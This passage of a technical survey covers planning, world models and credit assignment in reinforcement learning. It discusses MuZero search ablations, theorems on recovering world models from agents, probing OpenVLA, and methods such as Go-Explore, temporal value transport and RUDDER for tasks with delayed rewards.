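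The simulated search engine was better practice than a real one, probably because the trainers could make it less helpful. They instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open the pages. It went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4, while the agent trained with the live search engine fell to 1.5. Such instructions also helped when the team trained an agent to use software tools. Without them, simulated training lowered the agent's score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised it on another from 21.5 to 24.6. With them, the scores were 36.1 and 33.8.

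This is background planning on a large scale, since the finished agent acts without consulting the simulator. In another experiment, the team trained an agent itself to predict how its environment would respond, and its success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33 to 40 per cent. The predictions it wrote down before acting were right 78 per cent of the time, up from 70. In one task, it correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an address before it checked where to send the message, so the agent changed a different setting. This looks like decision-time planning in words. The team did not compare this agent with one given the same amount of other training, so something other than better prediction may have raised the scores.

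### Does search help more in training or in acting?

Search plays three roles in MuZero. It produces the policy that the network learns to match, chooses moves in the games from which the network learns, and chooses moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues removed these roles in different combinations. When they removed search from the learning targets, they calculated the targets by looking only one step ahead. When they removed it from the choice of moves, the agent followed its policy directly. They trained each version ten times on each of eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man with many mazes, Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

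| Search for learning targets | Search for training moves | Search for test moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search during training accounts for most of the improvement. Agents that trained with search and then acted without it kept a median of about nine-tenths of the full score. Results varied widely between tasks, however, and search during the test was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The experiment had no agent that searched only during the test, so it measures how much search during the test helps a policy that has already learned from search. A policy trained without search might gain much more.

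Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training learned reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go. More search during testing did not reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may have accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

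Search can fail even with a perfect model if the value function is wrong. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without regard to the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, the agent did much worse when it simulated each of its five possible actions and took the one with the highest predicted value than when it followed its policy. This was probably because the value function was unreliable for moves the agent rarely made. This weakness is less visible in tree search because the priors keep the search close to familiar moves.

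Hamrick and colleagues also tested the simplified Pac-Man agents in new mazes, because many people expect planning to help most in unfamiliar situations. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially when the agent had trained on only a few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of an agent that had trained on the new mazes. Search relies on the policy and value function, so it has little guidance when they don't carry over to a new situation.

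More recent results suggest that this conclusion depends on the kind of novelty. Zhou and colleagues compared ID-WM with a policy that had learned to imitate recorded movements towards a goal, though they did not repeat the earlier experiment. When the PushT goal was always the same, both succeeded every time. When the goal was random, the policy succeeded 21 per cent of the time and ID-WM 77 per cent. With extra training data, the policy succeeded 15 per cent of the time and ID-WM 100 per cent. ID-WM needs no value function for each new goal, because it can measure how close a predicted state is to the goal. If an agent has a good enough model and some way to judge the state a plan ends in, decision-time planning seems to add a lot when the agent hasn't already learned good answers, but little when it has. The single-level planner had a way to judge end states, but still succeeded only 10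 per cent of the time in the last test.

### Networks wired like planners

Some researchers have built the steps of a planning procedure into a neural network's architecture and left the details to training. A value iteration network (2016) applies the same layer repeatedly to a map of the environment. Each pass can update every square's value from its neighbours' values, much as Bellman's equation does, so information about a distant reward spreads one square per pass. TreeQN and ATreeC (2017) instead build a small tree of predicted hidden states, with a branch for each action, and pass values back to the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues discuss value iteration networks and TreeQN as earlier examples of models that, like MuZero's, learn to support good value estimates without having to reproduce the real environment.

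I2A (imagination-augmented agents, 2017) uses a learned model to generate several imagined futures. A recurrent network summarises each one, and the policy receives the summaries together with the output of an ordinary model-free network, so the agent can learn how far to trust its model. MCTSnets (2018) keep the outline of Monte Carlo tree search, but learned networks decide which branch to follow, what to store at each position and how to combine the results. Thinker (2023) lets the agent choose what to imagine. Before each real action, the agent takes several imagined actions inside a learned model, and reinforcement learning teaches it which ones are worth trying.

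This kind of architecture makes planning easier to learn but does not guarantee it. If training rewards only good final actions, the repeated layer in a value iteration network may compute something other than values, and I2A's policy may not use the imagined futures. DRC has none of these structures, so if it uses a planning procedure, it must have learned it in training.

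## Whether an agent trained without a model must contain one

A model-free agent that plans by predicting consequences must have learned a model of its world during training. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can calculate how its world works from its choices, whatever the agent's design or training. Such an agent "contains" a model in the sense that one can be recovered from its choices, which is a weaker claim than the word suggests.

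### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to an environment that is a Markov decision process without rewards. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other by some series of actions. The agent observes the state in full.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, on the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and into alternatives, of which it needs to complete only one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

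The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and outputs an action, with no randomness. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ bounds the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves half the time.

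Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), and the error of the estimate is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The limit shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. Even an agent that fails often (δ close to 1) reveals an accurate model if it stays within its bound on deep enough goals.

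### Reading a probability from choices

Take the slippery version of the two corridors, in which a left turn at the start leads to L1 four times in five and to R1 otherwise, and suppose that leaving either corridor brings the agent back to the start. An observer who does not know the figure of 0.8 can find it by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left now, then make ten more left turns at the start, of which at most k lead to L1.
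- Turn right now, then make ten left turns at the start, of which more than k lead to L1.

The first move only records the agent's choice and does not count as one of the ten tries. The agent can't influence where a left turn leads, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative. The observer repeats the question with different values of k and looks only at the first move each time.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
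|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Right |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Right |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Left |

A perfect agent switches at k = 8. The extraction procedure subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. With 100 tries, the agent switches at k = 80 and the estimate is 0.795. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model.

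An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative only if that is at least half as likely as the other. It therefore has to switch at 8 or 9, which gives an estimate of 0.75 or 0.85. With δ = 0.9, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 10. Each try adds two simple goals (turn left at the start, then arrive in the right place), so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. At that depth the theorem limits the error to 0.13 for a perfect agent and 0.4 for one with δ = 0.9. With 100 tries the limits fall to 0.04 and 0.13.

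For goals of depth one, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other procedure could do better for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose the goal is to be at L1 after one move. Left is the best move if left works 80 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, but also if the figures are 30 and 20, so the choice shows at most which action is better. If both actions had identical effects, every choice would be optimal, and the probability of reaching L1 could be anything from 0 to 1. Repeated tries avoid this problem because the observer can compare the unknown probability with a threshold k and vary k.

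### When the assumptions fail

Many trained agents act partly at random, and many cannot see the whole state of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. The corridor example shows why. An agent that chooses its first move by coin toss and then does its best succeeds half the time for every k, which is always at least half the best possible chance, even though its choices reveal nothing.

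The range of goals is a more serious restriction. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals up to a given depth, but their proof uses only a small family, like the questions about k. Cifuentes reduces the requirement further, to goals that offer only two sequences. These are still unusual goals, and few agents learn to make something happen at most seven times in ten. A Sokoban agent pursues the same goal on every level, so the theorem does not apply to it. Researchers have found a partial transition model in a Sokoban network, but they had to look inside the network.

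The theorem also allows an agent's model to omit rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent with goals of depth 201 can be off by about 0.01, so it could be zero.

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents that broke the regret bound. The agents had 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate results. A simplified version of the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Using deeper goals barely reduced the error for the least experienced agents, probably because their own model of the world was inaccurate.

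These agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, although the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, even from a flawed agent, but it provides no evidence about whether model-free training produces one.

### From values to a model

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) tested model-free agents in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They point out that, to yield a complete model, the earlier theorem needs a number of goals equal to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A world with 20 states and 5 actions, at depth 50, would require 100,000 goals. They instead studied agents trained on a few ordinary goals, each with its own reward function, and examined the agents' Q values as well as their choices.

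The Q values for a single goal often fit many different worlds, as the score of 8.1 in the corridors does. Each additional goal rules out some of them. Suppose an action can lead to squares A, B and C. Under one goal, arriving at these squares is worth 10, 5 and 0, including all later rewards, and the agent's Q value for the action is 5 (ignoring discounting). The action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A and C half the time each. Under a second goal, the squares are worth 0, 6 and 0, and the Q value is 0. The action therefore never leads to B, so it must lead to A and C half the time each.

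Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, does this on a larger scale. It holds the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model to fit them, whereas Q-learning adjusts values to fit the world. P-learning uses the model to predict where an action leads, then calculates what the action should be worth under each goal. It changes the model to reduce the difference between this result and the agent's Q value. The method needs the agent's Q values, its policy and the reward functions, but no further experience of the world.

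The number of goals needed to determine a unique model depends on how random the environment is. In a finite environment without randomness, almost any single reward function is enough, because it gives every state a different value and the agent's Q value then identifies the next state. If an action can lead to any state at random, guaranteeing a unique model takes at least as many goals as there are states, and their rewards must vary enough. Fewer goals are needed if each action has only a few possible outcomes. Learning values for one reward under many discount factors or policies is not, in general, a substitute for learning about different rewards.

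In FourRooms, a grid of 68 squares divided into four rooms, Letcher and colleagues extracted models from trained agents and used them to compute policies for two goals that the agents had never trained on.

| Version | Effect of a move | Training goals | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One square in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | In the chosen direction half the time, otherwise to one side of it | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
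| Teleporting | As in the deterministic version, but four squares lead to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers made the model easier to extract in some versions of the task. In the deterministic version, they added random noise to the rewards so that no two squares would have the same value. In the windy version, they restricted the extraction method to models in which a move either reaches a neighbouring square or leaves the agent where it was. The teleporting result is the most surprising, since the theory guarantees a unique model only with 68 goals.

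Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The agents trained on only four goals, each a fingertip position. Their Q values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. Part of this accuracy may come from the method, because P-learning started from a model in which almost nothing changes from one step to the next, which is probably close to the truth over a short time step. The policies trained inside the extracted model are better evidence, because they did almost as well as possible on three new goals: a more distant fingertip position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular pair of joint speeds. Larger networks tended to earn higher returns, and across 42 network sizes the agents with higher returns almost always yielded more accurate models (a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error).

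In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, one agent trained on four positions and another on four speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. However, the same fitting procedure produced both models and could have given them some of the same errors.

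P-learning has not been tried on very large worlds, and it does not cover partial observation or agents that learn no Q values. Within those limits, its results are good evidence that a model-free agent can learn enough to determine how its world works. But the researchers produced the policies for new goals by running a separate planning program on the extracted model. The Reacher agent itself had values for four fingertip positions and could not aim for a joint speed.

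### Recoverable, represented and used

A model can be recoverable from an agent, represented in it, or used by it, and these three claims are easy to confuse. A model is recoverable if someone can calculate it from the agent's choices or values. It is represented if the agent's activations encode the model's predictions in a form that a simple probe can read. Here, the agent uses the model if it relies on those predictions to plan at decision time.

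An observer can sometimes recover a model from an agent that does not represent one. For example, a complete table of optimal moves for every goal would meet all the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract an accurate model from it. An agent can also have a model without using it to choose actions, as Dyna-Q does after training.

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model. They argue, however, that the model must be encoded in the agent's activations, since these determine its policy. This is true only in a loose sense. The extraction procedure runs the agent on many goals and compares the results. On any one run, though, the activations only have to determine one action for one goal. The information could be spread across the network's weights without ever appearing in its activations as a prediction.

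Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a stricter test based on a network's internals. They reject the idea that perfect performance is enough, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table. On their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read some understandable aspect of the world from its activations. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

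- The model is *learned* if an equally simple function could not read the same thing from the network's input.
- It is *emergent* if an equally simple function could not read it from the network's output.
- It is *causal* if it helps to determine the output, which researchers can test with interventions.

One of their examples is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and researchers could make the network generate positive or negative text by fixing that neuron's value.

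This definition covers only the present state of the world. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could have an accurate map of its surroundings and meet all their conditions without being able to predict what an action would do. An agent must make such predictions to compare possible futures.

### The evidence from OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for knowledge of state transitions. They class its training as a form of reinforcement learning, but OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded movements, not from rewards.

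The researchers took 400 episodes of simulated tasks, such as moving household objects, and trained probes to predict how the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They measured this change in the network's embeddings, the numbers that encode the image before the main layers process it, averaged over the whole image. On new data, the best probes explained 9 to 18 per cent of the variation one step ahead, depending on the group of tasks, and 52 to 67 per cent 30 steps ahead. Probes given only the current embeddings did worse in every case. In an early version of OpenVLA, the activations had no consistent advantage over the embeddings, which suggests that the network gained the extra information during training.

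This partly meets the "learned" condition. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the best probe used both the activations and the embeddings, so the activations added information, but they did not necessarily predict better than the embeddings when used alone. The added information could also be a clearer description of the present. If the activations encode exactly where the arm and the cup are, the probe itself can learn what usually happens next.

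The "emergent" condition is harder to meet. The network outputs arm movements, which change the image, so a probe that detects "the arm is about to move left" can predict part of the change without using a world model. Molinari and colleagues did not compare their probes with ones given the chosen movement. They also did not test the causal condition, because averaging over the image prevented them from carrying out interventions.

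Even a probe that passed all these tests might be detecting the wrong kind of model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of what the environment would do under any series of actions from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. The second can be far simpler. In the paper's example, a hidden switch is either on or off. One action resets it at random, the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets an unreliable reading. Predicting the readings under any series of actions requires tracking a degree of confidence that the switch is on, which can take infinitely many values because the agent might leave the switch alone for any length of time. If the agent always resets the switch after one or two steps, a model with a few states is enough.

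The OpenVLA probes were trained on recordings that contain one course of action from each situation. They predicted the combined result of the current movement and many later ones, up to thirty steps ahead. A network could support such predictions by representing how a task normally unfolds. To compare futures, it would also have to predict the results of movements it does not make, which the probes did not test.

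## Tasks with delayed reward and what makes them hard

How much an agent's success at a long task reveals about planning depends on what made the task hard. A late reward can cause four different problems:

- Exploration: the agent may never come across the reward.
- Memory: the agent may need something it observed long ago.
- Credit assignment: the agent may get the reward without being able to tell which of its actions earned it.
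- Planning: the agent may have to choose between sequences of actions by predicting where each one leads.

An agent can explore, remember and assign credit well without planning, so a high score on a long task is evidence of planning only if the agent could not have earned it in some other way.

### How little a distant reward counts

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, of its value. Ten points at that distance are worth 0.07 points now, so an agent would choose a tenth of a point immediately over ten points 500 steps later. With a factor of 0.998, the distant reward keeps 37 per cent of its value.

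Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) explain in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* why designers usually avoid setting the discount factor close to 1. The return would then include hundreds of later rewards, most of them unrelated to the present action, and their random variation would hide the action's effect. Discounting removes much of this noise, but also the distant reward that the agent was supposed to learn about.

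### Finding the reward

DeepSea is a test of exploration from bsuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks that Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. It receives a penalty of 0.01/N for each move right and no penalty for a move left. If the agent moves right on all N steps, it receives a reward of 1.

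With N rows, an agent that moves at random gets the reward in an episode with probability 2⁻ᴺ. That is about one episode in a thousand with 10 rows, one in a million with 20, and one in 10¹⁵ with 50. The standard test lasts 10,000 episodes, so at 20 rows a random agent has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the reward at all. The small penalties make this worse, because until the agent finds the reward, all its experience favours moving left.

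Osband and colleagues compared three model-free agents on grids of up to 50 rows, and only Bootstrapped DQN coped well with the larger sizes. It uses Q-learning with neural networks, keeps several value estimates, trains each on a different sample of its experience, and follows a single one for a whole episode. The estimates disagree most about places the agent has rarely visited, so in some episodes it keeps heading towards them. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) describes a later Q-learning agent that tracks its uncertainty with a single network and solves DeepSea with 30 rows, where random play would succeed about once in a billion episodes.

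Osband and colleagues say that an agent exploring well must consider how its actions will affect what it can learn later. These agents do this with value estimates rather than by planning. An uncertain estimate at the bottom of the grid can raise the estimated value of the moves that lead there, just as a known reward would.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, became the best-known exploration problem in reinforcement learning. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a key. DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, scored 0 after 200 million frames of play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

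More training helped only a little. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents without special exploration methods scored at most 2,500, even with up to 22 billion frames. Agents that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states did better, and the best of them averaged about 11,500. A form of Monte Carlo tree search, which is a planning method, scored 0 even though it ran inside the game's own emulator and so had a perfect model. There were too many possible states for the search to explore effectively, and a search that never reaches a reward has no basis for preferring one action to another.

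Ecoffet and colleagues attributed the limits of novelty bonuses to two problems, which they call detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent explores part of one area, moves to another, and uses up the bonus there. By then it has forgotten how to reach the edge of the first area, and the way back no longer carries a bonus. In derailment, the agent knows how to reach a promising place, but the random actions it takes to explore knock it off course. If 1 per cent of its moves are random, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 moves without a random one.

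Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and the actions that led there. To decide whether a place is new, the basic version shrinks the screen to a tiny grey image, 11 by 8 pixels, and checks whether the archive already has a matching one. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return there directly by restoring the emulator's saved state.
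3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

The first phase produces long lists of actions that work only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way each time. In the second phase, a neural network learns from the best of these lists and practises in a version of the game with random disturbances until it can play reliably.

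In the version described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the final network averaged 43,791 points. The previous best under the same rules was 11,618, and human players averaged 4,753. When the researchers defined places by the player's room, position, level and keys instead of by the shrunken image, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

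Go-Explore's first phase arguably counts as planning under Sutton and Barto's broad definition, because it searches with a simulator and eventually produces a policy. It tries random actions and keeps what works, without comparing the predicted outcomes of different actions. The network that earns the final score chooses its actions from the screen, without access to the archive or the emulator's saved states. It can't be replaying a fixed script, because the test includes random disturbances, but it could be reacting to each screen with a learned response. A score in the millions is therefore little evidence of whether the network looks ahead.

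Restoring saved states is also not essential. In another version, the agent has to play its way back to each place by following the best recorded route one place at a time. This version averaged 97,728 points with the more informative definition of places. Its stored route represents future states and guides its actions, which brings it closer to planning than the network that plays from the screen. However, the agent keeps that route because it worked before, not because a model predicts that it will work again.

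### Memory and credit in two mazes

An agent that has found a reward may still fail to learn from it, and with many benchmarks researchers cannot tell whether memory or credit assignment caused the failure. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a memory length and a credit assignment length so that researchers can vary them separately.

The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent observations and actions that determines its next action. A policy that acts only on the current observation has a memory length of 1. Ni and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never needs a longer memory than it takes to predict the next reward and observation.

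Credit assignment length, or credit length, measures how long it takes for the best action to yield more reward than worse ones. In a given situation, each possible first action has a total reward over the next n steps, assuming the agent follows its policy afterwards. The credit length is the smallest n at which the best action has a higher total than every worse action. For a whole policy, it is the largest such number in any situation the agent meets, and for a task, it is the smallest value that any optimal policy achieves.

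In the two-corridor example, with a discount factor of 0.9, neither turn has produced any reward after one step. After two steps, turning right is ahead by 7.2 to 0. Turning left takes the lead only after three steps, by 8.1 to 7.2, so the credit length is 3. The memory length is 1, because the agent can always see where it is.

Ni and colleagues built two mazes to separate memory length from credit length. Each is a long corridor ending in a junction where the agent must turn one way or the other. In the passive T-maze, the agent sees at the start which turn is correct. It then walks down the corridor, receiving a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule, and gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn. In a maze of T steps, the memory length is T, but the credit length is only 1 because every wrong move along the way brings an immediate penalty.

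In the active T-maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to step back to read it. That step doesn't affect its rewards until the last turn. The memory length and the credit assignment length are now both T.

The model-free agents were trained with either an LSTM, a common recurrent network, or a transformer, which can access its earlier observations directly.

| | LSTM | Transformer |
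|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | Falters at 250 steps | Succeeds at up to 1,500 steps |
| Active T-maze | Fails at 250 steps | Fails at 250 steps |

Moving the sign by one square thus cut the longest maze the transformer could solve to less than a sixth of its previous length. The passive maze had shown that its memory was good enough, and its returns showed that it was reaching the junction, so Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle. Transformers did help at credit lengths of around 100, and extra layers helped further, but not at 250. The networks were small, so larger ones or other learning methods might do better.

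The agent may also fail because reading the sign does not help until it has learned to follow it, and it can learn this only in episodes when it happens to read the sign. In the passive maze, it reads the sign in every episode. The active maze therefore also makes it harder to learn to use memory, even though the agent must remember the sign for about the same number of steps.

DeepSea also tests both exploration and credit assignment. Its credit length is N by the same definition, because moving right looks worse until the last step. But N is at most 50 in the standard test, and value estimates can carry credit over that distance once the agent has found the reward.

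### A key, some apples and a door

In practice, it also matters how much rewards vary between an action and its delayed reward, which credit length doesn't measure. Hung and colleagues built their key-to-door task around this variation. The agent starts in a room with a key and gets no reward for picking it up. It then spends a long time in a second room collecting apples worth five points each. In a third room, it needs the key to open a door with a reward behind it.

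The number of apples varies at random. An ordinary LSTM agent with no discounting learned to take the key when this variation had little effect on the total reward, but its performance fell as the variation grew. Hung and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for this kind of learning signal. When the variance of the apple rewards is large, the signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to that variance.

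In a related task, the agent has to look for a coloured square in the first room and pick out the same colour in the last. The correct choice earns 10 points and a random choice earns about 3.25 on average, so seeing the square can raise the average score by a little under 7 points. The apple rewards have a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. If someone compared the average score of 28 episodes in which the agent saw the square with that of 28 in which it did not, the noise in the comparison would still be as large as the effect. The agent's task is harder, since it isn't told in advance to compare episodes by whether it saw the square.

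A passive version of this task, in which the agent starts facing the square, shows the difference between memory and credit assignment. An agent with a discount factor of 0.96 solved it, although at that rate a reward 500 steps away has almost no value. The agent had to remember the colour for 30 seconds, but the only decision that mattered came shortly before the reward.

### Solving these tasks without a plan

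In each of these tasks, the same simple rule works in every episode.

| Task | Memory length | Credit length | A rule that solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, N rows | 1 | N | Always move right |
| Passive T-maze, T steps | T | 1 | Walk to the junction and turn as the sign indicated |
| Active T-maze, T steps | T | T | Step back to the sign, then do the same |
| Key-to-door, T steps | Short | T | Take the key, collect apples, go to the door |

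An agent may need millions of steps to discover such a rule, but it can then follow the rule without predicting anything. In the key-to-door task, a trained agent that walks straight to the key may simply have learned that picking up keys has a high value, without planning to reach the door. A planner could also solve all four tasks, so we can't tell from success alone whether an agent plans.

A task more clearly requires planning when the correct sequence of actions changes from one episode to the next and the agent can't learn each sequence by practice, as in Sokoban. Even there, an agent may do fairly well with general rules of thumb.

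### Moving credit back in time

Temporal value transport, Hung and colleagues' solution to the key-to-door task, uses the agent's memory to decide which earlier steps should get credit. At every step, the agent stores a compressed description of what is happening, which it can retrieve later to help choose an action or predict its return. At the door, for example, it can predict its return better if it recalls whether it took the key.

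When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, the algorithm treats that moment as important. It multiplies the value the agent now predicts by a constant and adds the result to the reward at the earlier moment. If the agent recalls several moments, each receives a share that depends on how strongly the agent attended to it. With a constant of 0.9 and a predicted value of 10 at the door, the moment of taking the key would receive up to 9 extra points. Ordinary discounting at 0.99 per step would pass back only 0.07 over 500 steps.

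Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in a preprint with the same title, report that the agent at first takes the key by accident in a few episodes. From these it learns to recall the key when it reaches the door, because this improves its predictions. The recall then sends value back to the first room, and the agent begins to take the key on purpose.

With this method the agent learned to fetch the key reliably, while the comparison agents did not. It also solved a five-stage task in which it needed a key to see a colour and had to remember the colour to choose correctly at the end, with a long period of collecting apples before each of the later stages. One drawback is that the added rewards are fictitious and can favour the wrong behaviour. The agent did slightly worse with the method on one task that needed memory but no long-range credit assignment. The mechanism never operated in Montezuma's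 Revenge, because the agent has to find a reward by chance before there is any value to send back.

RUDDER (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) redistributes reward among the actions in an episode without adding to the total. An LSTM reads the whole episode and predicts the final return at every step. Each action then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. Ignoring the apples, suppose opening the door is worth 10 points, and the agent currently takes the key in one episode out of five and always opens the door when it can. At the start, the LSTM predicts 2. When the agent takes the key, the prediction rises to 10, so that action immediately receives a reward of 8. If the agent leaves the room without the key, the prediction drops to 0, so leaving receives a reward of -2. Opening the door brings no further reward because the prediction is already 10.

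The changes in the LSTM's predictions add up to the original return, with a correction at the end if the predictions were wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this keeps the best policy the same, which temporal value transport does not guarantee. If the redistribution is perfect, no action affects the expected rewards that come after it, so the agent can learn an action's worth by averaging the immediate rewards for that action.

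On three small artificial tasks, RUDDER learned faster than every method in the comparison, and its advantage grew steeply with the delay. It beat Monte Carlo tree search as well as model-free methods on a task where the agent had to defuse a bomb instead of immediately running away from it. Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard model-free agent raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, and its LSTM has trouble with very long episodes.

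Later methods assign rewards to steps without analysing a network's predictions. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), some train a network to give each step its own reward, so that the rewards add up to the return, and one spreads the return evenly over all steps.

These methods improve the signal the agent learns from. RUDDER's LSTM predicts the return for actions the agent has already taken, and the trained agent doesn't need the LSTM to act.

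### Separating an action's effect from luck

Many agents learn by making an action more likely if the return that followed was better than a baseline, usually the expected return. Suppose the agent takes the key, finds an unusual number of apples, and finishes with 110 points when the baseline was 80. It credits taking the key with 30 points, although 20 of them came from the apples. Such errors cancel out over many episodes, but they slow learning.

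A better baseline is the score the agent would have got without the key in the same episode, with the same apples. If that is 100 points, the key gets credit for exactly 10. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train what they call counterfactual world models to supply such baselines. These models get a record of what happened and predict only what a different action would have changed, whereas an ordinary world model has to predict the whole future, including the apples.

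One way to train such a model is to use pairs of simulated episodes with the same random events but different agent actions. Where no such pairs exist, Kim and colleagues start from an ordinary world model that turns random noise into images. They work backwards from the observed image to the noise that would have produced it, then run the model forwards from that noise with a different action.

Exact counterfactuals provably do not bias learning, as long as the random events do not depend on the agent's policy. The method is also guaranteed to reduce noise, compared with simulating fresh futures from the same state, when luck affects the return much more than it affects the difference that actions make. For groups of four episodes, one real and three imagined, this guarantee requires the first effect to be at least 3.8 times as large as the second. The apple example easily meets this condition,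 because the key is worth 10 points however many apples there are.

The researchers tested the method on the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over or ducks under random obstacles. Agents trained with counterfactuals from the true simulator hit 3.29 per cent of obstacles, against 7.31 per cent for agents trained with fresh simulations. With learned models, the figures were 3.77 and 7.89 per cent. Across 15 training runs, the standard deviation was 14 percentage points for fresh simulations and 0.4 for counterfactuals from the true simulator, which suggests that a few failed runs account for much of the difference in averages. The main benefit may therefore be that training fails less often.

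This agent does background planning. It has a world model, and its training compares alternative courses of action, which is a large part of planning. But the comparison happens after the agent has acted and is used only to improve the policy.

### Scoring the steps of language-model agents

The same problems have returned in the training of language-model agents, which may issue hundreds of commands before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for such agents and found that researchers commonly create extra signals for intermediate steps, because a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Some train a second model to score each step.

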